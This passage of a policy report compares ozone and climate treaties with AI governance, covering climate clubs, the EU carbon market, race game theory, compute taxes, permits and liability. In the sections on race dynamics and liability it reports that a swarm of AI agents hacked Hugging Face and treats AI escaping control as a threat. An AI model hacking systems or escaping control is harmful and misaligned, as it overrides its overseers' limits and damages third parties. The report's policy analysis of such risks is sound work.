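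| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

At moderate tariffs, the most ambitious club, with a target carbon price of $100, produced a lower average carbon price than a club with a $50 target, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join. The tariff also did less damage to outsiders when the club had few members.

For example, at a carbon price of $25, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off joining a club of rich countries than staying out if the club had no tariff on outsiders. With a 4 per cent tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion, because it could tax imports from outsiders. Even after the $8.2 billion loss, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

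Most of that incentive comes from taxing other countries, which would no longer be possible once they had joined. But the club could still keep its members. Nordhaus estimates that if every other region were a member, a tariff of only 2 per cent would cost the United States $10 billion a year, more than the $8.2 billion it would save by leaving.

These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate. A member that faced new tariffs on its exports would gain much less, and might lose. The club would also break current trade rules, so Nordhaus proposes that countries amend them to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. But agreeing on those amendments would already take much of the cooperation that the club is meant to bring about.

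A later proposal, *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024), needs fewer countries to agree at the start. An inner group sets a high carbon price, and other countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of it. Members of the inner group have an extra reason to raise their price, because the others must then raise theirs. In the model, the stable inner group is just the United States and the European Union. Global emissions cuts are four and a half times what countries would make without coordination, but well short of the ideal.

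### Europe's border charge as a partial test

No government has tried Nordhaus's club, but the European Union has introduced a related measure, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026 it has applied a carbon charge to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers are due to start buying certificates to cover the charge in February 2027.

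The charge depends on how much carbon dioxide was emitted in making the product. Suppose making a tonne of steel emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €80 per tonne emitted. Once the scheme is fully in force, in 2034, the importer would owe €160. If the exporting country had already charged its steelmaker €30 per tonne emitted, the importer would owe only €100, and the exporter's government would keep the other €60. This gives foreign governments a reason to introduce carbon prices.

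Nordhaus expected this type of charge to persuade few countries to join, because it applies only to goods that cross the border and most emissions come from things that don't. He gave the example of American coal power, which the charge would hardly affect because the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. His own tariff falls on all of a country's exports because it is meant to make staying out expensive. The European charge has the narrower purpose of preventing European factories from losing business to places with no carbon price.

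Some countries have moved in the direction the EU wanted. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Turkey passed a law that year to create one. Both sell to Europe, so they had an obvious reason to prepare for the EU's carbon charge on imports. But China started its market before the EU adopted the charge, and both governments had been planning carbon markets for years.

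The charge is also still small. The EU is phasing it in as it withdraws its own factories' free permits, starting with 2.5 per cent in 2026. If the steel in the example were about as clean as the EU's standard for free permits, its importer would owe roughly €4 a tonne this year. A fair test would compare countries that export a lot of these goods to Europe with similar countries that don't, some years after the charge becomes expensive. If Nordhaus is right, even the heavy exporters will adopt carbon prices mainly in their export industries.

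### The European carbon market

The carbon price behind that charge comes from the EU Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005. The EU sets a cap on total emissions from power stations and heavy industry and issues permits up to that amount. A company must hand in one permit for each tonne it emits. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to those that can't. Some people now propose similar permits for the compute used in AI.

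When the system began, governments had to decide without reliable figures how many permits their companies needed, and the companies had an incentive to ask for too many. In spring 2006 the first verified data showed that governments had issued more permits than companies needed. Within weeks, the price of a permit fell from about €30 to roughly half that. Companies couldn't save these permits for the next period, so by the end of 2007 they were worth almost nothing.

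A second surplus built up after the financial crisis of 2008. Factories produced less and needed fewer permits, but the cap stayed the same. Companies had also bought large numbers of cheap credits for projects in poorer countries. By 2013 there were about 2 billion spare permits, more than a year's worth of emissions, and the price had fallen below €5. A company that expected the price to stay that low had little reason to invest in cleaner equipment.

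The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million permits. It then set up a reserve, which since 2019 has automatically withdrawn permits from the market when the surplus is too large. In March 2018, the EU adopted a law to strengthen the reserve and to cancel, from 2023, many of the permits it held. The same law made the cap fall by 2.2 per cent of its original level each year from 2021, compared with 1.74 per cent before. The price rose sharply in 2018 and passed €100 for the first time in February 2023, soon after governments had agreed to lower the cap faster, by 4.3 per cent a year from 2024.

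By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the system were about half their 2005 level. The carbon price accounts for only part of the fall. Over the same years, governments subsidised wind and solar power, industry went through a deep recession, and some coal plants closed because of age or other rules.

In *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (2020), Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin used the sectors outside the system to estimate what those inside it would have emitted without it. They calculated that the system cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of the EU's total emissions.

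Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans (2023) compared plants in the system with similar plants outside it in four countries and found that the system cut emissions by about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues (2024) did the same for French manufacturers and found a cut of 14 to 16 per cent. They found no sign that the firms had shrunk or moved their dirtier work abroad. The firms seem to have bought more efficient equipment instead.

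These are better estimates of the system's effect than the overall fall of a half, though large and small plants may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. They also come mostly from years when permits were cheap. A price of €80 has probably done more, but its effect is harder to measure because energy prices also jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Bayer and Aklin think the EU carbon market worked at low prices partly because companies expected the rules to get tighter. If so, a government can change behaviour before its policy becomes expensive, provided companies believe it will follow through. The EU could make a promise of tighter rules fairly believable because it has courts and can fine companies that don't hand in enough permits. Its member states had given up some of their independence long before they agreed to a carbon market, so the market's success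 is weaker evidence of what a treaty between rival powers could do.

### How restraint became cheaper

Subsidies instead reduced the cost of cutting emissions. In the ten-country example, a cut costs a country 5 and brings it a benefit of 2, so a charge on outsiders must exceed the difference, 3. If new technology lowered the cost to 3, a charge just above 1 would be enough. If the cost fell below 2, every country would cut emissions without a treaty.

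Solar panels have come closest to this. According to the research site Our World in Data, a solar module cost $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The price fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number of panels ever made doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, reduce the price by almost 90 per cent.

Somebody had to buy solar panels while they were still expensive. Japan subsidised solar roofs in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed solar producers a price far above the market rate for 20 years and charged the cost to electricity customers. Chinese companies then built enormous factories, with help from the Chinese government, to supply Germany and other subsidised markets. The subsidies were high for the amount of electricity the early panels produced, but their larger benefit went to countries that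 bought panels later at a fraction of the price.

Lower prices lead people to buy more solar panels, so rising sales alongside falling prices don't prove that subsidies made panels cheaper. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik tried to separate the causes in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018) by calculating how much each change in design and manufacturing had saved. They attributed about 60 per cent of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market, mainly by encouraging companies to do research and build larger factories. Public research explains part of the rest.

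Batteries followed a similar path, but makers of cameras, phones and laptops paid for the early improvements because they needed light batteries. Subsidies for electric cars in China, Europe and the United States then created a much larger market. The research company BloombergNEF found that the average price of a battery pack fell from more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $137 in 2020 and $115 in 2024. Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Trancik (2021) attributed more than half of an earlier fall, from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, to research, especially in chemistry and materials. Climate policy therefore deserves less credit for cheap batteries than for cheap solar panels, at least in the early years.

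Free riding did much less harm with solar panels than it does in a treaty. A country that had contributed nothing to developing the panels still reduced its emissions when it bought them to replace coal, and its purchases helped lower the price further. It didn't need to trust its neighbours or inspect their power stations. But cheap solar power doesn't require anyone to close a coal plant, and where electricity demand is growing quickly, much of the solar power adds to fossil fuel generation instead of replacing it.

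## How far the comparison between climate and AI holds

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used climate change to urge action on AI and to explain why it may not come. In October 2023 he said that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and couldn't afford the same delay with AI, as Milmo reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*. He suggested starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. By February 2025 he was less hopeful. "Just look at climate," he told Axios (2025) at a summit in Paris where the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement. "There seems to be less cooperation." In July 2026 he proposed that the United States take the lead by setting up a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown, according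 to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

People looking for a model for an AI treaty often choose the ozone treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single international body to develop the most advanced AI, cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead uses the IPCC and the climate treaties as a model for rules that governments base on science and keep updating.

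Others use the comparison to argue that AI is the harder problem. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, said that the remedy for climate change was obvious ("just stop burning carbon"), but that with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Fortune, 2023). Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that governments still struggle to act on climate change, a slow crisis on which scientists largely agree, whereas AI moves fast and there is no consensus. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat the Montreal Protocol as a partial model, but think AI is harder because it moves faster and involves more varied and competitive players.

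### Nine features side by side

The comparison can support almost any conclusion, depending on which treaty and which features a writer picks.

| | Ozone | Carbon | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | A few chemical companies | Almost every business and household | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Months |
| Visibility of harm | A hole that scientists could measure | Gradual and uneven | Minor incidents so far; the worst could come suddenly |
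| Ease of measurement | Good, even from abroad | Fairly good | Good for chips, poor for capabilities |
| Gain from breaking ranks | Small | Moderate | Possibly a lasting lead |
| Safer substitutes | Available within years | Expensive at first, now often cheap | None for the most capable systems |
| Agreement among scientists | Partial at first, then strong | Strong | Weak |
| Leverage over outsiders | Strong | Moderate and little used | Strong over most countries, limited over China |
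| Harm one outsider can do | In proportion to its emissions | In proportion to its emissions | Possibly as much as everyone together |

Many of the procedures of climate diplomacy would be too slow to be useful for AI. Countries are expected to make new pledges under the Paris Agreement every five years. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would increase almost 100-fold between rounds. A country must also give a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months for an AI agreement, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time and members would need to be free to respond if an outsider started one. About 70 per cent of 86 other international agreements require more than four months' notice.

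The comparison holds only partly for measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whoever emits it, but the same amount of computing produces more capable AI each year as researchers find better methods and data. Finke points out that a cap on the compute used for training would therefore not stop progress. Governments can count chips, but they can't tell from the count how dangerous the resulting AI is. They would also have more trouble detecting violations. Scientists in South Korea and Japan could trace a banned gas to eastern China by sampling the air, but a company that trains a model in secret releases nothing similar that drifts across borders.

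Scientific agreement may matter less than people think. *World Ozone Day*, from the German research institute IDOS, notes that scientists in the 1980s had not settled whether certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Governments still signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. In Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold games, students cooperated just as well when they didn't know how large the loss would be, but mostly failed to cooperate when they didn't know what threshold would trigger it. AI researchers disagree about both the size of the loss and the threshold. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that opinion on AI is also much more divided than opinion on nuclear weapons was after Hiroshima.

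### Why AI may be harder

The online essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes the strongest case that climate change is the easier problem. It ranks the outcomes for each player from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Climate, short term | Climate, long term | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone holds back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A player breaks ranks alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Nobody holds back | 2 | 2 | 2 |
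| A player holds back alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Climate change and AI both start as prisoner's dilemmas. The essay argues that climate change later turns into an assurance game, because damage makes polluting less rewarding, countries deal with one another for decades, and everyone can see the harm. AI has none of these features. Using AI doesn't wear it out, so the leader may pull further ahead. Whoever reaches AGI first may win permanently, which would leave no later round for punishing cheats. Rivals also can't easily see each other's capabilities or the hidden faults in an AI system. The incentive to race exists even if the prize isn't real, as long as the people deciding whether to race believe in it.

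Dasdan gives a formula that shows how these differences combine. Suppose two rivals agree to hold back, and each threatens to race forever if it catches the other cheating. The agreement can last only if:

G / v ≤ ψδ / (1 − δ)

Here G is what a side gains from cheating in the round when it cheats, and v is how much better joint restraint is than joint racing. ψ is the chance that the rival notices the cheating, and δ can stand for the chance of another round. In this report's first payoff table, a cheat gets 4 instead of 3, so G is 1. Each side gets 3 under joint restraint and 1 under joint racing, so v is 2. The next table gives the smallest chance of another round at which the agreement survives, for this value of G and a larger one.

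| | Rival always notices cheating | Rival notices one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating gains 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Cheating gains 6 | 75% | 92% |

Countries expect to negotiate about emissions for decades, so they would pass even the hardest of these tests, but two rivals who both thought AGI was months away might fail all of them.

The essay is less convincing about climate change. Damage has been building up for decades, but each country suffers only part of the harm from its own emissions, so it still has an incentive to pollute after the damage becomes obvious. Cheap solar panels and batteries have probably done more to weaken that incentive than visible damage has.

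The essay also contains a good objection to its own argument. Winning the race is worth 4 only if the winner can control what it builds, and racing makes control less likely. If both sides believed this, the payoff for breaking ranks would look closer to 1, and AI would become an assurance game too. Evidence of AI systems escaping control could persuade them.

A swarm of OpenAI's agents has already hacked Hugging Face. No one was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Governments might learn from a disaster of that size and still be able to act. Chatham House, the London think tank, thinks that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only after a crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets. But the first large AI failure could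 also be so severe that governments have no chance to respond, whereas carbon emissions do their damage over decades, which gives people time to notice.

### Why AI may be easier

An AI treaty would need fewer parties than a climate treaty, which should make it easier to reach and enforce. Climate treaties have to involve almost 200 countries. Barrett showed that when only two countries are involved, each can always make a believable threat to scrap the treaty if the other cheats. American and Chinese companies are far ahead of everyone else in frontier AI, according to The Cairo Review, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the danger for now. Chesterman stresses that a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it, but governments still control the companies' markets, their infrastructure and many of the things they need.

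Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could catch up in AI. No country can control access to coal in the same way, because coal is found all over the world.

Dasdan nevertheless rates AI as a much harder problem than climate change. He grades each problem from low to extreme on five features and combines the grades into an index, which is 1,000 for climate change and 3,981 for transformative AI. The two get the same grades for the number of players, the harm to others and the collective loss. AI is two grades worse on the incentive not to cooperate and one grade worse on enforcement.

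These grades are Dasdan's own judgments, and small changes to them can change the scores considerably. He grades the number of players in AI as high, although his description of "low" (a few players with stable identities) fits a race between two countries quite well. If that grade fell to low, and the enforcement grade improved from extreme to high because governments can count chips, AI would also score 1,000. Dasdan acknowledges that monitoring compute could make verification partly possible. He also notes that a larger collective loss raises the index even though it can make cooperation easier, because the players have more to lose if it fails.

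Leaders may also have more reason to fear an AI catastrophe than a climate one. Much of the harm from a country's emissions falls on foreigners and on people not yet born, whereas Americans could be among the first to suffer if an American company lost control of an AI system. In this respect AI is more like ozone depletion, where a ban on CFCs would have paid for itself in the United States even if no other country had acted. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress saw signs that American and Chinese concern about losing control might be an opening for talks on slowing down.

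But as in Tan's model of two states, this fear slows a government less if it expects a rival to run the same risk anyway.

### Which lessons carry over

The ozone treaty's trade restrictions on non-members worked because members controlled the big markets and lost little by closing them. Control of advanced chips would give members of an AI agreement similar power over most countries. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to deny non-members the access that members get. But the United States already keeps its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten China with. It could offer China chips for joining, but that would strengthen China if the agreement later collapsed.

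An AI agreement would also need nearly complete control over outsiders. A country that makes 1 per cent of the world's CFCs causes 1 per cent of the harm, but the same draft treaty compares a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

Some people conclude from the Paris Agreement that an AI treaty should be hard to leave. Finke finds that no country has left the ozone treaties, but that countries never had much to gain by leaving them. Finke expects members of an AI agreement to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they can shut down one another's data centres. A government that expected superintelligence to make it the most powerful in the world might not mind a bad reputation. Making a treaty harder to leave may also lead some governments to refuse to sign it, or to cheat instead of leaving.

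The ozone treaty could set clear limits because officials knew which chemicals to count. An AI agreement could limit either compute, which is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, or dangerous capabilities, which matter more but are hard to test. Finke describes this as a general trade-off between accurate conditions and ones that everyone can verify. Members of the ozone treaty kept tightening their targets as the science improved, which *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* calls one of the secrets of its success. Members of an AI agreement could do the same, but they would have to revise a compute limit far more often. A body modelled on the IPCC, which took 33 years to publish its first six assessments, would be much too slow to advise them.

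A fund brought poorer countries into the ozone treaty by paying the extra cost of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a joint safety project could similarly license valuable inventions to its members at an affordable price. That might make an agreement fairer and more popular. According to Chesterman, the United Nations counted about 100 countries in 2024 that belonged to none of the seven main international AI initiatives. But poorer countries don't build frontier AI, so paying them would reduce the danger only if developers might otherwise move there. The ozone fund also helped persuade China to join that treaty, but China is unlikely to give up a chance at superintelligence for payments on that scale.

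The climate lesson that applies best to AI may be to draft agreements before there is political support for them. American officials had fully drafted the amendment on HFCs years before countries adopted it in 2016, so it was ready when political opinion shifted. Chatham House recommends preparing AI agreements in the same way. This approach requires a crisis that leaves governments enough time to use the draft, but it doesn't require a cheap substitute, a precise measure of danger or power over China.

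### Ozone, carbon or neither

Frontier AI is most like ozone depletion in who has to act. A few companies make the dangerous product, and a few governments could regulate them.

Frontier AI is more like carbon than CFCs in what companies and their customers would have to give up. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care about CFCs, so DuPont could sell them something else. Customers for frontier AI want the capability itself, which is also the source of much of the danger. For many jobs, weaker AI is a safe enough substitute, but it can't replace a system that people buy because it is the most capable.

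AI differs from ozone depletion and climate change in the two respects that matter most to the race. Some people expect AI to let whoever leads dominate the world, and a single project could cancel out everyone else's restraint. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI on both counts. The comparison with ozone is therefore most useful for ordinary commercial competition, where a lead lasts months and a common rule costs each company fairly little. It is much weaker for a race to AGI between states that believe the winner takes everything.

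A safe substitute for dangerous AI systems would do the most to make AI resemble the ozone case. Finke cites a research agenda for building AI systems that are mathematically proven to meet safety requirements. If such systems were nearly as capable as the dangerous ones, and the leading companies could sell them, those companies might support a ban on the rest, as DuPont came to support a ban on CFCs.

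## Proposals to change what developers pay and gain

AI companies have no safe substitute to sell for their most capable models, but governments could still make going fast less profitable. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, going fast earns a developer 1 more than being careful, whatever the other does. A charge of more than 1 for going fast would make both careful, even if neither trusted the other. Cutting the payoff for going fast against a careful rival from 4 to 2 would achieve less, because each developer would then be careful only if it expected the other to be.

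### Putting a price on risk

A corrective tax charges people for the harm their activity does to others. The economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920, gave the example of factory smoke. The tax should equal the expected harm from one more unit of the activity. If a training run adds one chance in 100,000 of a catastrophe that would cost other people $10 trillion, the company should pay $100 million. It would then go ahead only if it valued the run at more than that. If the tax fell along with the risk, the company would also pay up to $50 million for precautions that halved the risk.

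Officials can't set such a charge without an estimate of the risk. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies leave out of their decisions, but consider any figure for it inherently speculative. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones values a life at roughly $10 million, as American policymakers do. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in the United States has an expected cost of about $3.4 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance has an expected cost of $340 million. Nobody can tell which probability is closer to the truth for a particular model, so an official could easily set the charge ten times too high or too low.

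James Lester raised another problem in an online discussion of one such tax. A flat tax on compute would charge the same for two equally large training runs, even if one added more risk. The first company to train a new generation of AI moves the whole field forward, while companies that later train similar models add less danger. If the first run adds a one in 100,000 risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe and an equally large later run adds a one in a million risk, the right charges are $100 million and $10 million. A carbon tax can charge all motorists the same rate because a thousand of them do about a thousand times as much harm to the climate as one.

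Lester suggested taxing only models that come close to the best existing one or surpass it. The tax would fall mainly on whoever is ahead, so it would also reduce the reward for being first. He acknowledged that his argument rests on an intuition about where the danger comes from. It holds if the main danger is that a pioneer shows everyone else what is possible. But if each system has its own chance of escaping control, the second and third companies should pay nearly as much as the first.

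*Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* points out that a tax can also come too late, because nobody could enforce it against a dangerous AI that had already started using computers for its own ends. Companies would therefore have to pay before a training run, perhaps when they bought the chips.

Unlike voluntary restraint, a tax applies to every company in a country at once, so a company that slows down in response doesn't fall behind its domestic rivals. This matters because, in Gan's model of three companies, the fear of falling behind accounts for most of the cost of waiting. But a company that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by being first may pay the tax and carry on. That is the right outcome if the tax is set accurately, but it is dangerous if the tax is far too low.

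### The tax debate of 2026

Most of the AI taxes that American politicians proposed in 2026 are meant to raise money, not to slow development. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on work, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). If AI replaces workers, the government could lose revenue just as more people need its help. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes several bills and plans that respond to this risk or to the effects of data centres on their neighbours.

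| Sponsor | What the proposal would tax | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | Electricity in data centres above 1 megawatt, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, clean-up and infrastructure |
| Greg Casar | Tokens, the small units of data that models process, at a rate linked to unemployment | Job programmes |
| Ron Wyden | The gross receipts of data-centre operators | Mainly people harmed by AI's effects on the economy |
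| Bernie Sanders | Half the stock of the biggest AI companies, once | A public wealth fund |

None of these proposals would do much to slow a race. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, about 0.2 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. A data centre using a steady gigawatt would pay about $88 million a year. Sanders's tax would be very large, but companies would pay it only once, so it would add nothing to the cost of the next model.

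Token taxes mostly fall on the wrong activity for this purpose. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) recommend charging them at the point of sale, which suits their aim of protecting workers and public revenue. But the tax wouldn't apply to a model that a company uses only to build the next one. It could even lead companies to move some chips from serving customers to research.

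Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that one tax can't easily both slow AI and raise money, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax. For example, a 10 per cent tax on $100 billion of compute raises $10 billion if companies buy as much as before. A 100 per cent tax that ended 90 per cent of those purchases would also raise $10 billion, but it would slow AI much more. Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more heavily, whether or not it comes from AI.

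Economists generally dislike compute taxes as a way to raise revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption, because a tax on chips discourages investment that would make everyone richer. They think compute taxes become useful only much later, if AI systems come to dominate the economy. But they explicitly exclude taxes meant to change behaviour, including those that would reduce existential risk, so their analysis is not an argument against a tax to slow dangerous development.

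Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, objects to both kinds because a tax would raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and everything else that uses compute. He doubts that any law could define taxable compute without either leaving loopholes or taxing every device with a processor. He also argues that the government might do better to subsidise compute, because companies learn from one another's progress without paying for it. That argument is weaker for frontier AI, because if the danger comes from advancing the whole field, as Lester thinks, the knowledge that spreads to rivals is part of the harm.

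The most common objection is that companies would go elsewhere. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places already attracting data centres, and predicts that an American tax would barely slow AI worldwide. This objection is strong against a tax on buildings or electricity, but weaker against a tax on all the compute a developer uses worldwide, because OpenAI can rent foreign computers much more easily than it can stop being an American company. Neither tax would reach Chinese developers.

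ITIF also doubts that the government needs the money. It calculates that tax revenue would shrink only if labour's share of income, now about 57 per cent, dropped by 5 percentage points within a year. Since the early 1950s, the share has fallen by about 0.1 points a year. This is a reasonable reply to fears about revenue, but it doesn't address the risk of catastrophe, and the past is a poor guide if AI can do most jobs.

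Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Most existing tax law instead lowers developers' costs. According to Ramzanali, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, not all of it for AI. The total is more than 40 times what Salinas's tax would raise.

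Ending such tax breaks has some support on both sides of politics. Wyden wants to withdraw several of them from data centres. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes blocking data centres but would also end their subsidies. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* lists a bill from Republican senator Bernie Moreno that would tax state and local incentives for large AI data centres at 100 per cent.

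The Democrats retook both houses of Congress in November. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax laws by a simple majority, while most other rules for AI would need 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump could still veto the tax laws.

### Permits for risky training runs

A tax fixes the price of an activity and leaves companies to decide how much of it to do, while a permit system fixes the amount and lets the market set the price. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that fixing the amount is better when slightly too much of the activity would do enormous harm, which many people fear is true of AI development.

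In a 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a permit system for compute. A regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on how much compute they use and on signs of what the model will be able to do. It would then cap the compute available for such runs in a given period and issue permits up to that amount, auctioning some or all of them.

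The number of permits a company needs also depends on how safe it is. Independent evaluators examine its safeguards and the ways people could misuse its models, and the regulator turns the results into a risk multiplier. Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits, each worth $10 million, and two companies each want to use 50 units of compute.

| | Company A | Company B | B with better safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
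| Compute | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Risk multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Permits needed | 40 | 75 | 50 |
| Cost | $400m | $750m | $500m |

The companies together need 115 permits, which is more than the cap allows, so they can't both go ahead as planned. B can train a smaller model, buy permits from A, or improve its safeguards. Better safeguards would bring both runs under the cap and save B $250 million, so B has a reason to spend up to that much on them. Christoph's scheme thus makes large training runs more expensive and safety work more profitable.

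The regulator audits companies at random and raises penalties for repeat offences. Christoph aims to make complying cheaper than cheating. If a secret run saved a company $500 million in permits and auditors caught one cheat in ten, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion.

Trading permits is less obviously useful for AI than for carbon, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, while it may matter a great deal who trains the most powerful AI. The highest bidder could be the company keenest to win the race. It could also buy extra permits to keep rivals out, and economic models give conflicting results on whether fewer companies would make the race safer.

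Compute is also a rough guide to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it because officials can measure it before a company trains a model and outsiders can verify it, but accepts that it will become less useful if more compute stops producing more capable models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and recommends against using it alone to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The risk multiplier is meant to correct for this, but it requires evaluators to express a company's safety as a number, which is much harder than measuring compute.

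Companies could also avoid the threshold. Christoph acknowledges that they might split one large run into several small ones, and a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) notes that developers increasingly combine several models with other software, so that no single model accounts for what the whole system can do. Counting all the compute a company uses for research would close part of this loophole, but it would also require watching companies more closely, a power Christoph worries governments could abuse.

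He replies that banking regulators face similar problems when they require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because before the 2008 financial crisis banks bought huge amounts of mortgage securities that the rules wrongly treated as safe. European governments also issued too many carbon permits at first. With AI, even a cap set at the right level would soon be too loose, because training methods keep improving.

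A rival proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), would cap only the compute that companies use to serve customers, on the grounds that limiting development would be harsh and unrealistic. The cap is meant to make AI more efficient and would not slow frontier research. Companies that reached it might even use their spare chips for training.

The United States could probably run Christoph's system alone for a while, because so many leading developers are American, but it would need to count the training runs they do abroad and watch for foreign companies catching up. No country caps training compute. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to decide which models may pose a systemic risk. Companies whose models exceed it have to test them and manage the risks, but they don't have to train smaller models.

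### Making companies pay for accidents

Under liability law, courts rather than officials decide how much a company pays, and only after harm has occurred. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has the right incentive to prevent it, even if the government knows nothing about the technology.

Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds its wealth. Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $100 billion. A company with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only 1 per cent of it, or $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would remove the danger, even though the precaution would be worth $100 billion to society. And if the disaster killed most people, there might be no courts left to make anyone pay.

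*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage and a one in ten chance of causing a smaller accident first. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. If the court would award $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the company should expect to pay that full $1 billion, and a company with $100 billion could afford the $10 billion award.

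The method works less well for larger risks. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and the same one in ten chance of a smaller accident, the damages would have to be $1 trillion. The company could pay only $100 billion, so its expected loss would be about $10 billion. That is ten times its expected loss without the punitive damages, but only a tenth of the expected harm. The method also fails if the first accident is the catastrophe.

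The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard such a case would be to decide. OpenAI's agents did little damage, but a judge would have to estimate how likely it was that a similar escape would do much more. American courts would also have to depart from usual practice, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. And companies facing huge penalties for small accidents would have a strong reason to hide them, so the law would have to punish concealment even more severely.

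Compulsory insurance tackles the same problem before an accident. If the company in the first example had to insure itself for $500 billion, an insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $5 billion, five times what the company would otherwise expect to pay. The insurer would also want to inspect the company's safeguards and could charge less if they were better.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes rules for AI developers modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers would be liable for the most serious accidents whether or not they had been careless, and nobody else in the supply chain could be sued. In return, their liability would be capped, though at well above what they could pay themselves, and they would have to carry insurance for it. A 1957 law already applies a version of this system to American nuclear plants. Each plant must buy a set amount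 of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the plants contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The cap makes the risk insurable, but the public bears any losses above it.

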